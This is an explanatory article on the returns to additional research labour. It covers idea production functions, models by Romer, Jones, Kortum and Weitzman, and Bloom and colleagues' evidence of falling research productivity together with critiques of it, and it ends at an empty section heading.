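# Returns to additional research labour: when more researchers produce new knowledge

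## What it means for more researchers to produce more knowledge

Returns to additional research labour are the gains in new knowledge from adding researchers, whether people or machines that can do the same work. Economists study these returns because they regard new ideas as the main source of lasting growth in living standards. The subject now matters outside economics too, because artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to carry out research tasks. A company can copy a program far faster than a university can train a scientist, so the number of "researchers" could soon grow faster than ever before. It is unclear how much new knowledge this would produce, and the record of human research gives some reason for caution.

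Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, seeks to explain this steady growth, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, finds that it has continued. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that US research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth stayed level or fell.

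The number of researchers worldwide has continued to grow. It rose by 4.4 percent a year from 2015 to 2023, or roughly 40 percent in total, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). The OECD (2026), whose members are mostly rich countries, reports that researchers' share of employment in its average member country rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent between 2015 and 2024.

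A car maker that hired 23 times as many workers would expect roughly 23 times as many cars. The contrast with research is partly a matter of units, since 2 percent growth adds more to a large economy than to a small one. But units don't explain all of the contrast, and the comparison with cars also has a more basic flaw.

### Why a second discovery is worth so little

A computer company can double its output by building a second factory identical to the first and staffing it with equally skilled workers. It does not have to design the computer again, because the same design can be used in any number of factories. Economists call ideas nonrival because using an idea in one place leaves no less of it to use elsewhere. Machines, fuel and an hour of a surgeon's time are rival, because whoever uses them keeps others from using them at that moment.

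Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a survey of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and a little sugar that saves children from dying of diarrhoea. Each child needs a fresh supply of salts. Nobody needs to discover the proportions again. (Nonrivalry is a different thing from free access. A patent can keep people from using an idea, and people can forget one, as happened with Roman concrete.)

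A single discovery can be enormously valuable because it can raise everyone's productivity at once. A new computer helps one worker, while the code for the first spreadsheet program helped any number of them. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head. But repeating a discovery adds very little, because everyone can already use the first one. Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research and development (R&D) teams, with twice the money and staff of one between them, could do the same work twice, and that two copies of a blueprint are no more useful than one. A second team's agreement may usefully make people more confident in a result, but it does not add a new one.

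The argument that guarantees a doubling of cars therefore doesn't guarantee a doubling of ideas. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, treats research much like any other production, with more researchers producing more new ideas just as more workers produce more goods. Trammell's observation is compatible with this but adds a condition. Extra researchers add to knowledge only to the extent that they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do those tasks at the same time, and combine the results.

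### A formula for the flow of new ideas

To say how strong the effect is, economists separate the stock of ideas from the flow. The stock, A, is the useful knowledge people have accumulated so far. The flow, dA/dt, is the amount they add to it per unit of time, such as a year. Research effort, S, is the quantity of research input.

Research effort is hard to measure. One method is to count researchers, but the total depends on who is included. The OECD counts managers and engineers who design and oversee R&D projects, as well as scientists. Bloom and colleagues instead divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This has the advantage of including equipment as well as people. Also, if an expanding field has to hire less talented people at lower pay, each of them adds less to measured effort. Both methods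 probably miss a lot of research. Jones suspects that official figures undercount research in general, since they usually leave out work such as starting a new firm.

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses more than four decades of data on US firms to estimate the elasticity of a firm's patents to its R&D spending. The estimate is 0.26 at the start of the period and 0.48 near the end. At 0.48, a firm that doubles its R&D spending can expect about 40 percent more patents, if the relation holds for so large a change and the spending causes the patents.

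With these terms the standard idea production function, a formula for the rate of new ideas, fits on one line:

dA/dt = θ·S^λ·A^(1−β)

θ (theta) stands for everything that affects research apart from the amount of effort and the existing stock of ideas, such as the quality of institutions. The two exponents are the parameters of interest.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of the current flow of ideas to current research effort. If λ is 1, twice the researchers produce twice the ideas. If λ is 0.75, they produce 68 percent more, and if it is 0.5, 41 percent more. One added researcher contributes λ times what the average researcher contributes. Duplicated work is the usual reason for thinking that λ is below 1, but a value above 1 is mathematically possible and would mean that researchers make one another more productive. The value may also depend on how fast a field expands. Bloom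 and colleagues point out that a field that tries to double its research within a year will have more duplication, and a worse shortage of talent, than one that grows gradually to the same size.

The exponent β (beta) concerns what past discoveries do to present ones. It is easiest to see after dividing both sides of the formula by A, which turns the flow of ideas into a growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = θ·S^λ·A^(−β)

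If β is zero, the stock of ideas drops out of the right-hand side, and a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is positive, proportional improvements get harder as the stock grows. When β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help researchers make larger absolute additions, which Jones calls the "standing on shoulders" effect, but the additions don't grow fast enough to maintain the percentage rate. When β is above 1, even the absolute additions shrink, much as fish get harder to catch when a pond is being fished out. Some papers instead use the exponent φ (phi), where φ = 1 − β.

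Jones estimates that β is roughly 3 for the US economy as a whole if λ is 1. At that value, each doubling of the stock of ideas cuts the percentage growth from a given research effort to an eighth of what it was and the absolute addition to a quarter, so the same effort produces less by either measure. The decline is much milder for computer chips, where β is about 0.2 and each doubling of chip density lowers the percentage growth from a given effort by only 13 percent.

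Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. Dividing the growth equation by S gives θ·S^(λ−1)·A^(−β). This can fall because ideas are getting harder to find (β above zero), because a growing number of researchers get in one another's way (λ below 1), or because θ has dropped, perhaps after a change in policy, a possibility that Fort and colleagues think the growth literature has neglected. We can't tell from a measured fall alone which of these happened. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 for their main results, which attributes the whole decline to ideas getting harder to find. They argue that a lower λ would change the size of the trend but would not remove it.

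### This year's ideas, permanent growth and the long-run level

People who disagree about whether more researchers "work" are often answering different questions. One such question is whether an extra researcher raises this year's output of ideas. For a given stock of ideas, the answer is yes whenever λ is above zero.

Whether an extra researcher permanently raises the growth rate depends almost entirely on β. The growth models of the early 1990s, beginning with Romer's, in effect set β to zero. In these models, permanently doubling the number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate, so a 23-fold rise in research effort should have raised growth enormously. It did not, and Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, concluded that the prediction was inconsistent with the evidence from industrialized economies. If β is above zero, a one-time increase in research effort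 raises the growth rate only temporarily.

After the effect on growth wears off, technology remains at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached. In the long run, one percent more research effort raises that level by λ/β percent. This ratio, which the next section derives, is called the return to research and written r. The effect on the level of technology can be very large, and it can take a long time to arrive.

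Suppose technology is improving by 1 percent a year when a country doubles its research effort and then keeps it at twice what it would otherwise have been. If λ is 1, growth jumps immediately to 2 percent. For several values of β, the table shows how many years it takes for half of the extra growth to disappear, which Jones calculated, and the eventual gain in the level of technology, which follows from r.

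| β | Years until half the extra growth is gone | Eventual level of technology, compared with no increase in effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 | 32 times as high |
| 1 | 41 | twice as high |
| 3 | 14 | 26 percent higher |
| 5 | 8 | 15 percent higher |

At a β of 0.2 nobody alive at the time of the change could tell the temporary boost from a permanent one. At a β of 3 the boost is half gone in 14 years, and the country ends up with technology about a quarter better than it would have had. That is a poor result for anyone who hoped for permanently faster growth and quite a good one for anyone who wanted to be richer. History fits this picture reasonably well. In a rough calculation, Jones attributes about 0.7 of the 2 percentage points of annual US growth since the 1950s to the rising share of people who work in research. In the model that share can only have level effects, because it cannot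 rise forever. Those effects have still supplied a third of US growth for half a century. (The split depends on an assumed value for the overall strength of increasing returns, so the 0.7 is best taken as a plausible size and no more.)

### Yardsticks for new knowledge

Nobody can look up the value of A, although the discussion so far has treated it as a number someone could. Bloom and colleagues admit that even the units of ideas are troublesome, and they define ideas so that a constant flow of new ones produces constant percentage growth. They add that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Measuring the returns to research requires an observable proxy for ideas, and every candidate has at least one serious flaw.

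| Yardstick | What it measures | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | The rise in output from given amounts of labour and capital | It also changes when workers and capital move to better or worse uses |
| Chip density | The number of transistors on a computer chip | It is one trait among several, and chip makers have turned some of their effort to saving energy |
| Crop yields | The harvest from a given area of land | Weather and fertiliser affect the harvest too |
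| Patents | Inventions to which someone holds a legal claim | Many ideas never become patents |
| Papers | Published research | A trivial paper adds as much to the count as an important one |
| Solved problems | Answers to questions that a field had already posed | A new question or concept does not register |
| Algorithmic efficiency | The inverse of the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of capability | The result depends on the test that defines the capability |

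Productivity growth has a serious flaw as a measure of new knowledge. Jones notes that measured productivity declined for two decades in Italy and Spain. Neither country lost ideas, so the decline was probably due to misallocated capital and labour. If misallocation can lower productivity for twenty years while knowledge grows, then flat productivity growth is, on its own, weak evidence that researchers have stopped finding things. Chip density and crop yields are less vulnerable to this problem because they are more closely tied to the research itself, but they cover only a small part of it.

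The choice of measure can even determine whether research productivity appears to rise or fall. Fort and colleagues find the familiar decline when they measure output by growth. Since 1977, R&D inputs in their data have tripled, while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat. But when they count patents instead, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. They conclude that growth, not ideas, has become harder to find.

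In Fort and colleagues' data, a firm's patents predict its growth at least as well in the later years as in the earlier ones. The link should have weakened if patents had simply become easier to get and contained less new knowledge. Citations and "breakthrough" patents, which are attempts to adjust for quality, also rose relative to R&D. Fort and colleagues themselves raise an objection that has some force, which is that patents cover only a subset of ideas, and the unpatented ones may be those that have become scarce.

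## How models turn researchers into ideas

None of these measures directly shows how much an added researcher contributes. That depends on the exponents λ and β, which economists have to infer. Most of the debate has been about β, and it began with a model that sets β to zero.

### A permanent boost to growth

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, makes the flow of new designs proportional both to research effort and to the stock of existing designs:

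dA/dt = θ·S·A

This is the standard formula with λ = 1 and β = 0. To justify the second part, Romer compares an engineer today with one from a hundred years ago who had the same number of years of education. Today's engineer gets more done because other people have solved a century's worth of design problems.

The growth rate is then θ·S. If a doubling of researchers raises it from 1 to 2 percent a year, technology a century later is about 2.7 times as high as it would otherwise have been, and the gap keeps widening. (S here means education and training put into research, not heads, so a large population does not produce fast growth by itself.)

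More design work can be worthwhile even when each extra hour adds less. Romer imagines a firm that could spend 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte disk drive or 20,000 hours on a 30-megabyte one. The second 10,000 hours add half as much storage as the first. But if the firm doubles its design hours and workers and runs two factories instead of one, it makes three times as much storage a year, because both factories use the better design. Other inventors can also benefit, because a patent on a widget stops them from selling widgets but not from using what they learn from the patent to design a different product. Nobody pays the first inventor for that help, which is partly why the market in Romer's model employs too few researchers.

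The permanent boost to growth depends on the flow of new ideas being exactly proportional to A. Romer concedes that this makes unbounded growth more an assumption than a result. He defends the assumption partly because it is convenient and partly because recent history gave no sign that research opportunities were shrinking. He treats whether they would shrink as an empirical question.

### Many more researchers, no faster growth

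In a companion to the paper that rejected these models, Jones (1995) counted scientists and engineers in research and development. The United States had fewer than 200,000 in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. Japan went from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. If growth were proportional to the number of researchers (θ·S), productivity growth should have risen about as steeply. Instead, it showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan.

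Jones argues that combining countries to allow for ideas crossing borders doesn't solve the problem, because the number of researchers rose in all four countries studied (France was the fourth). Allowing for delays between research and its effects doesn't solve it either. A fall in θ could solve it, but in the United States θ would have had to fall by about four fifths in under four decades, at just the pace needed to hide the effect of the extra researchers. Jones dismisses such a continual decline as ad hoc. That seems right for a decline that has to cancel the whole effect, though it doesn't rule out the smaller fall in θ that Fort and colleagues consider.

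Some economists have kept a permanent effect in another way, by supposing that a larger economy makes more kinds of products and spreads its researchers across them. Research per product then stays level as the economy grows, and growth speeds up only if a larger share of people do research. Jones (2002) reports, however, that this share tripled in the United States between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75% of workers, and US growth did not speed up to match. Economists still disagree about which family of models fits better, but a simple count of researchers is hard to reconcile with either version of the permanent effect.

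The remedy in Jones is to let β be greater than zero.

### Steady growth from a growing number of researchers

With g for the growth rate of technology, the growth equation is

g = θ·S^λ·A^(−β)

Suppose that β is positive, that θ is constant and that research effort grows at a rate n. The growth rate of a product of powers is the sum of the separate growth rates, each multiplied by its exponent, so g itself changes at the percentage rate

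λ·n − β·g

Growth is steady when this is zero, which gives

g = (λ/β)·n

Growth also moves towards this rate from either side. If technology grows faster than (λ/β)·n, ideas get harder to find faster than the extra researchers can make up for, and growth slows. Below that rate, the extra researchers more than make up for the rising difficulty, so growth picks up.

To find the effect on the level of technology, solve the first equation for A:

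A = (θ·S^λ/g)^(1/β)

Permanently doubling research effort, relative to the path it would otherwise have followed, leaves the steady growth rate g unchanged, so in the long run A is 2^(λ/β) times what it would have been. The return to research, r = λ/β, appears in both results.

Take λ = 0.75 and β = 3, so that r = 0.25. Researchers whose number grows by 4 percent a year then sustain growth in technology of 1 percent a year. If their number suddenly doubles and afterwards resumes its 4 percent growth, the flow of ideas rises at once by a factor of 2^0.75, or 1.68. The extra growth then fades:

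| Years after the doubling | Growth of technology per year | Level of technology, compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 percent | the same |
| 10 | 1.43 percent | 6 percent higher |
| 25 | 1.24 percent | 11 percent higher |
| 50 | 1.10 percent | 15 percent higher |
| 100 | 1.02 percent | 18 percent higher |
| Long run | 1 percent | 19 percent higher |

After a century, the doubling has raised technology by 18 percent. With a β of zero and a λ of 1, it would have multiplied technology by 2.7.

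If the number of researchers stops growing altogether, growth in this example falls from 1 percent to half a percent after 33 years and to a quarter of a percent after 100. Technology goes on improving without any ceiling, only more and more slowly. In the long run the number of human researchers can grow no faster than the population. Jones therefore concludes that long-run growth depends on population growth and not on subsidies for research. Software that does research would loosen this limit. (If better technology in turn makes that software cheaper or more capable, n is no longer fixed from outside, and the formula for steady growth does not apply as it stands.)

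A long record of steady growth is enough to estimate r, but not the two exponents behind it. A λ of 0.25 with a β of 1 also gives r = 0.25, so 4 percent growth in researchers still produces 1 percent growth in technology, and doubling the number of researchers still leaves technology 19 percent higher in the end. But growth jumps only to 1.19 percent at first, and after 25 years technology is 4 percent ahead instead of 11. The difference matters for predicting what a sudden surge of researchers would achieve within a decade or two, but the historical record comes mostly from gradual growth, in which the two cases look alike.

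In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to AI software. They also consider a β below zero, at which growth accelerates even if research effort is constant. They call a β of zero a knife-edge between fading and accelerating growth, but Jones points out that growth explodes even at zero if the number of researchers keeps rising.

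### Drawing ever rarer improvements

The formula allows a positive β but doesn't explain why β would be positive. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) offers an explanation based on how people search. The paper addresses why US patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994) gave a simple version of the answer.

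In this version, each researcher occasionally has an idea for making some product. The idea's quality is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and the idea is useful only if it beats the best one so far for that product. The first draw always does. The second has a chance of one half, the third a chance of one third, and the hundredth a chance of one in a hundred, because the best of a hundred draws is equally likely to be any of them, whatever the shape of the distribution. The first 100 draws therefore produce about five improvements on average, and the next 900 produce between two and three. For improvements to arrive at a steady rate, the total number of draws has to grow exponentially.

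The distribution of technique quality determines how large the improvements are. If quality were distributed like human height, each new best technique would tend to beat the last by a smaller margin, and percentage growth would fall towards zero even if the number of researchers grew exponentially. Kortum shows that a steady flow of improvements produces steady percentage growth only with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of possible techniques better than q is proportional to q^(−k). Each new best technique then beats the previous one by the same percentage on average, however good the previous one was.

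In the standard formula, this gives λ = 1 and β = k, so β measures how fast better techniques become rare. If β is 3, techniques that are twice as good are eight times as rare. λ is 1 because every draw is new and no researcher duplicates another's work.

Kortum derives the Pareto shape from the requirement that growth be steady, not from evidence about inventions, and says that a direct test would need detailed data on them. The model also has trouble matching US data. When Kortum chooses parameters that reproduce the growth of research staff and productivity, the model tends to predict a larger share of resources in research than the economy devotes to it. Statistical estimates of r, generally below 0.1, give a more realistic share. But with those estimates, industrial research explains only 10 to 20 percent of observed productivity growth, and doubling that research would raise the long-run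 level of technology by at most 7 percent.

A more basic difficulty is that researchers learn where to look. *Innovation as a search process*, a short note on the model, attributes fading growth to researchers searching "the same old distribution" while the state of the art improves. The note then assumes instead that the worst idea a researcher is likely to have improves in step with the best technique in use. Under that assumption, the chance of success stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can sustain growth forever, and β is again zero. Kortum had left such learning out to keep the model simple, but according to the note, the published version lets research improve the distribution. If researchers learn only part of what they would need to keep up, β lies between zero and k. Its value then depends on how much rarer better techniques become and how much earlier techniques guide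 researchers, and nobody has measured these two effects separately.

### Combining old ideas

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) asks what new ideas consist of. An agricultural research station gets new plant varieties by crossing existing ones, and researchers may get new ideas in much the same way, by combining old ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* retells Weitzman's example of Edison, who tried thousands of materials to find one that would work as a light bulb filament.

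The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, and two hundred form 19,900. If researchers could try every pair, and a constant fraction of them worked, the flow of new ideas would rise roughly with the square of the stock. This relationship corresponds to a β of −1, and growth would accelerate even with a fixed number of researchers.

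Weitzman argues that growth is limited by people's ability to turn an abundance of potential ideas into usable ones. Suppose each researcher can work through only a fixed number of pairs of ideas a year. Once there are more untried pairs than researchers can work through, the flow of new ideas depends only on the number of researchers. With A as a simple count of ideas, β is then 1. An abundance of possible ideas is therefore not enough to sustain exponential growth, but an extra researcher always has something to work on.

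In this model, promising candidates pile up because too few people are available to develop them, so a machine that only proposed ideas would add little. In the search model, by contrast, good candidates become rare, and researchers spend most of their time on ideas that turn out not to be improvements.

AI might help a great deal if it could tell good proposals from bad ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) model the search for a drug among all the compounds that can be made from N molecular building blocks, each of which is either in the compound or not. With 30 building blocks there are more than a billion compounds. A predictive model ranks them by their chance of success, and the chemist tests them from the top, stopping at the first success or when the chance no longer justifies the cost of a test. Better predictions mean fewer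 tests per discovery. This would count as a higher θ in the standard formula, because each unit of effort achieves more. Agrawal and colleagues add that the gain may not appear without heavy investment in testing capacity.

More research capacity can also change which combinations people try. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) give every pair of ideas a distance, which measures how unlike they are. One of their examples links two distant fields, astronomy and medical screening. Scientists used existing algorithms to sharpen the Hubble Space Telescope's blurred first images, and the same algorithms were later used in medicine for early screening. In the model, distant combinations succeed less often but add more to knowledge when they do, and each firm chooses how distant a combination to try.

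AI performs a share of the research tasks and makes it easier to combine any ideas, especially those that are far apart. As this share rises, firms at first combine ideas that are further apart. But AI also helps their rivals. A successful firm earns monopoly profits only until the next innovation displaces it, and a discovery that combines distant ideas gives rivals more opportunities to make that innovation. Beyond some level of automation, firms may therefore combine ideas that are closer together.

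In the main simulation, distance peaks when AI performs about 80 percent of the tasks. Knowledge keeps growing faster beyond that point because discoveries become more frequent. In a second simulation, with different parameters, distance peaks at about 25 percent and growth peaks at about 70 percent. Bazzichi and colleagues did not estimate these parameters from data, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The fall in distance also depends on the assumption that distant discoveries give rivals more to build on. Without that assumption, distance never falls as automation rises. It seems likely that in less stylised settings, too, discoveries can become smaller as they become more numerous, in which case counting them overstates the gain in knowledge.

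Bazzichi and colleagues also include crowding. In their main simulation, they assume a λ of 0.5, which means that doubling the number of research firms working at a given distance produces only 41 percent more discoveries. Neither the search model nor the recombination models explain the value of λ, which matters at least as much as β when the number of researchers suddenly increases.

### What the formula takes for granted

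S counts researchers as if they were interchangeable. Romer's model allows for differences in training, but two people with the same schooling count the same even if one is far better at choosing problems. In the search model, every researcher has ideas at the same rate and draws them from the same distribution. The formula therefore can't be used to decide whether a million copies of a competent researcher are worth as much as a million people who differ in what they know and how they think.

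A is a single stock, and every researcher can use all of it at once. Nonrivalry makes this possible in principle, but learning what others have found takes time, and most of what a chemist could learn is of no use to a historian. A single A also averages over fields, though one may be nearly exhausted while another has just opened up. The effect of adding researchers would then depend greatly on which fields they joined. Kortum's model includes many products but assigns ideas to them at random, so nobody can concentrate on the neglected ones. He admits that this is a strong assumption.

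The exponents are also constant. With λ at 0.75, the formula predicts that a thousand times as many researchers would produce 178 times as many ideas this year, whether the number of researchers starts at ten or ten million. It sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at the same time. Estimates of such exponents mostly come from data in which research effort grew by a few percent a year. Cunningham and colleagues write the formula with constant exponents because that is the usual form, but they let the exponents vary in their own analysis. They warn that accelerating growth may not keep accelerating, since the elasticities that produced the acceleration can change.

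## The measured fall in research productivity

In Romer's model, research productivity never changes. Bloom and colleagues tested this prediction on computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole US economy, and it failed in almost all of them. In most of their cases, research productivity fell by 3 to 11 percent a year.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses data on single products, such as corn, to test models in which a growing economy spreads its researchers over more and more products, because national totals can't refute those models.

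### What is divided by what

The wage by which Bloom and colleagues divide research spending is the average income of American men with at least four years of college. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a year when such graduates earn $10,000, and $50 million when they earn $50,000. Its effort is 1,000 researchers in both years. Dividing by consumer prices would be a mistake, because graduates' pay usually rises faster than prices. Effort would then appear to grow, and research productivity to fall, even if the same number of people kept producing the same growth. (Dividing by GDP per person instead of graduate pay gives similar results.)

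Chips are the simplest example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a continuous growth rate of about 35 percent a year. Over the same period, research effort rose by a factor of 18.

| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of chip density, percent a year | 35 | 35 |
| Research effort (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Research productivity (first row divided by second) | 35 | 1.9 |

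A fall by a factor of 18 over 43 years is about 6.7 percent a year (ln 18 = 2.89, and 2.89/43 = 0.067). Bloom and colleagues, using unrounded figures, get 6.8 percent, which means research productivity halves about every ten years. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, chip density would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014.

β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips that is 6.8/35, or about 0.2.

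The factor of 18 depends on which research is counted. The data cover 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, many of which also do research on other things. When Bloom and colleagues use patents to estimate how much of each firm's research concerns semiconductors, the factor drops to 8. A broader count gives 26. Counting only Intel's research gives 347, mainly because Intel had just 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. In the later version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues also replace transistor counts with the semiconductor industry's productivity growth, and research productivity then falls by a factor of 5 to 13 between 1975 and 2011. The size of the fall is therefore quite uncertain, but research productivity falls on all of these measures.

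### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

Average US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues compare yield growth with two measures of research, one limited to better seeds and the other also including protection against weeds and pests. For corn, seed research rose by a factor of 23 between 1969 and 2009 while the growth rate of yields fell by a little more than half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 52. Cotton is the exception when crop protection is included. Research on it rose by only 70 percent, yields grew faster than before, and research productivity rose by 1.3 percent a year.

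One measure of output in medicine is the number of new drugs that US regulators approve. This number has shown little trend since 1970, although Bloom and colleagues calculate that drug companies' research effort rose by a factor of about 15. New drugs per unit of effort fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving an overall fall by a factor of 5.

Counting drugs gives minor and major remedies equal weight, so Bloom and colleagues also estimate the years of life gained from lower mortality in cancer and heart disease. Research spending by disease is hard to find, so they measure effort by the number of publications or clinical trials. These are rough substitutes, and they give different results. For all cancers together, research productivity fell between 1975 and 2006 by a factor of 4.8 when measured per trial, but only 1.2 when measured per publication. Neither fall was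 steady. The years of life gained per trial rose until the mid-1980s and then dropped steeply, from more than 8 per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over 1 in 2006. This pattern suggests that ideas in some fields may get easier to find before they get harder to find.

The evidence from firms is broader but cruder. Among 469 listed US firms that Bloom and colleagues followed over three decades, research effort rose by a factor of 3.8, and sales growth per unit of effort fell by a factor of 9. Some of that fall probably reflects age, since a firm that survives for thirty years tends to grow more slowly at the end than at the start. Sales can also rise for reasons unrelated to ideas. But the decline also appears in census data on US manufacturers, at 7.8 percent a year, or 6.0 percent if research effort is measured by the number of scientists.

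For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Most of this comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort, and slower productivity growth accounts for the rest, a factor of less than 2. The effort measure uses a broad definition of research that includes some spending on software, music, books and films. Research productivity has fallen by a little over 5 percent a year on average, which means it halves about every 13 years. To keep growth constant, the country would have to double its research effort about every 13 years.

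The table gives the estimates of β. The last column is the eventual gain in the level of technology from permanently doubling research effort, calculated from β with λ set to 1.

| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Long-run gain from doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3 percent | 3.4 | 23 percent |
| Chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8 percent | 0.2 | 32 times as high |
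| Corn, seed research only | −9.9 percent | 7.2 | 10 percent |
| Corn, with crop protection | −6.2 percent | 4.5 | 17 percent |
| Soybeans, seed research only | −7.3 percent | 6.3 | 12 percent |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | −4.4 percent | 3.8 | 20 percent |
| Cotton, seed research only | −3.4 percent | 2.5 | 32 percent |
| Cotton, with crop protection | +1.3 percent | −0.9 | the formula gives no fixed level |
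| Wheat, seed research only | −6.1 percent | 6.8 | 11 percent |
| Wheat, with crop protection | −3.3 percent | 3.7 | 21 percent |
| Listed firms, by sales | −11.1 percent | 1.1 | 88 percent |

Bloom and colleagues give no β for medicine, because their measures of medical output are not percentage growth rates.

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, although β is much lower for chips, because companies expanded chip research very quickly and chip density rose a million-fold. Even a small β produces a large decline in productivity when density rises that much. Companies presumably found the extra research worth paying for because better chips are useful in so many industries.

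All of these estimates use a λ of 1. With λ at 0.75, the decline for the whole economy shrinks from 5.3 to 4.1 percent a year, and β from 3.4 to about 2.6. But each doubling of effort also achieves less, and the two changes nearly cancel. The economy still has to double its research about every 13 years, and the return to research, λ/β, stays at about 0.29. However, the productivity of cancer research, measured by publications, changes from falling to rising slightly.

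### Percentage gains and absolute gains

The fall for chips depends on counting each idea as a percentage improvement. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that the number of transistors added to a chip each year was about 1.2 million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, then 18 times as many researchers were producing 1.2 million times as many ideas, and their productivity had risen 64,000-fold. The transistor counts are the same under either definition, so they aren't evidence for one over the other. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an early commentary on Bloom et al., also questions percentages as the benchmark.

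For disease, Bloom and colleagues measure progress in years of life gained rather than the percentages they use elsewhere, because life expectancy has risen in roughly a straight line. Guzey and colleagues object that anyone who chooses a measure because it makes past progress look steady will find falling productivity whenever the number of researchers rises. They add that each further year of life might well take more ideas than the last, because the risk of dying climbs steeply with age. On that assumption, they calculate that medical research was 1.2 times as productive in 2006 as in 1975.

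Bloom and his co-authors say in their reply, which Guzey and colleagues print as an appendix, that they chose exponential growth because rising living standards depend on it. They argue that if some technologies improve only linearly while research effort grows exponentially, exponential growth is even harder to achieve than they had claimed.

This defends the claim about growth well, but it defends the word "ideas" in the title less well. The objection also applies less widely than the chip example suggests. Guzey and colleagues note that crop yields and US productivity have grown roughly linearly. Corn yields rise by about as many bushels per acre each year as they did in 1969, but with 23 times as much seed research. US productivity has risen by about the same absolute amount each year since 1950, while research effort has grown several-fold. In both cases, the absolute gain per researcher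 has fallen too.

This is to be expected from the estimates of β, because the absolute gains from a given effort shrink only when β is above 1. β is far below 1 for chips, but far above 1 for the whole economy and in nearly all the crop estimates. The choice of measure therefore determines whether researchers appear to have become more or less productive for chips, but affects only the size of the fall for corn and the economy.

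### Doubts about the measurements

Guzey and colleagues think that economists should never use productivity growth to measure innovation. US productivity fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 percent and American life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Measured output can also fall when a free product replaces a paid one, even if people are better off. Wikipedia, for example, replaced the printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and has far more readers than it ever had.

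These flaws are serious, but they would have to be enormous and growing to reverse the result. If statisticians missed one percentage point of growth every year, they would understate growth but still get its trend right. Bloom and colleagues calculate that their measures of research effort double every 10 to 15 years, so true growth would have to double as often for research productivity to stay constant. If growth was 1.5 percent a year in the 1930s, it would have to be about 35 percent now. The official figures may greatly understate the value of the internet, but they are very unlikely to understate it by that much.

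The measures of effort are easier to attack. Guzey and colleagues show how four adjustments could remove the whole decline for chips:

| Adjustment | Rise in relevant research effort since 1971 |
|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues' main estimate | 18-fold |
| Leave out research that is not about semiconductors | 8-fold |
| Leave out semiconductor research that is not about chip density, such as work on solar cells | 4-fold |
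| Allow for talented people leaving for software | no change |
| Allow for firms becoming older and more bureaucratic | down by half |

Only the first adjustment is based on data, and it is one of Bloom and colleagues' own alternatives. The others are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues say they find it implausible that the relevant research effort stayed constant. They do show, as they intended, that the number 18 is sensitive to such adjustments.

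The adjustment for talent deserves the most attention. Bloom and colleagues' measure allows for talent only if pay reflects ability, and Guzey and colleagues object that pay varies less than ability. They cite studies that followed mathematically gifted children into adulthood. Compared with those who only just made the top one percent, those in the top quarter of a percent were 6 to 18 times as likely to earn a patent, publish a scientific paper or complete a science doctorate. If the best people are six times as productive as other researchers but don't earn six times as much, an industry that loses them will seem to have more research effort than it does. Nobody has measured how large this effect was in semiconductors.

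Bureaucracy, by contrast, is a possible reason why each researcher achieves less, so adjusting for it does not remove the measured fall. Bloom and colleagues allow for such reasons, including a decline in publicly funded basic science and firms doing research mainly to protect their market position. The distinction matters a great deal for judging whether ideas are running out, but less for predicting what another thousand researchers would achieve in the same firms.

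### Old fields and new ones

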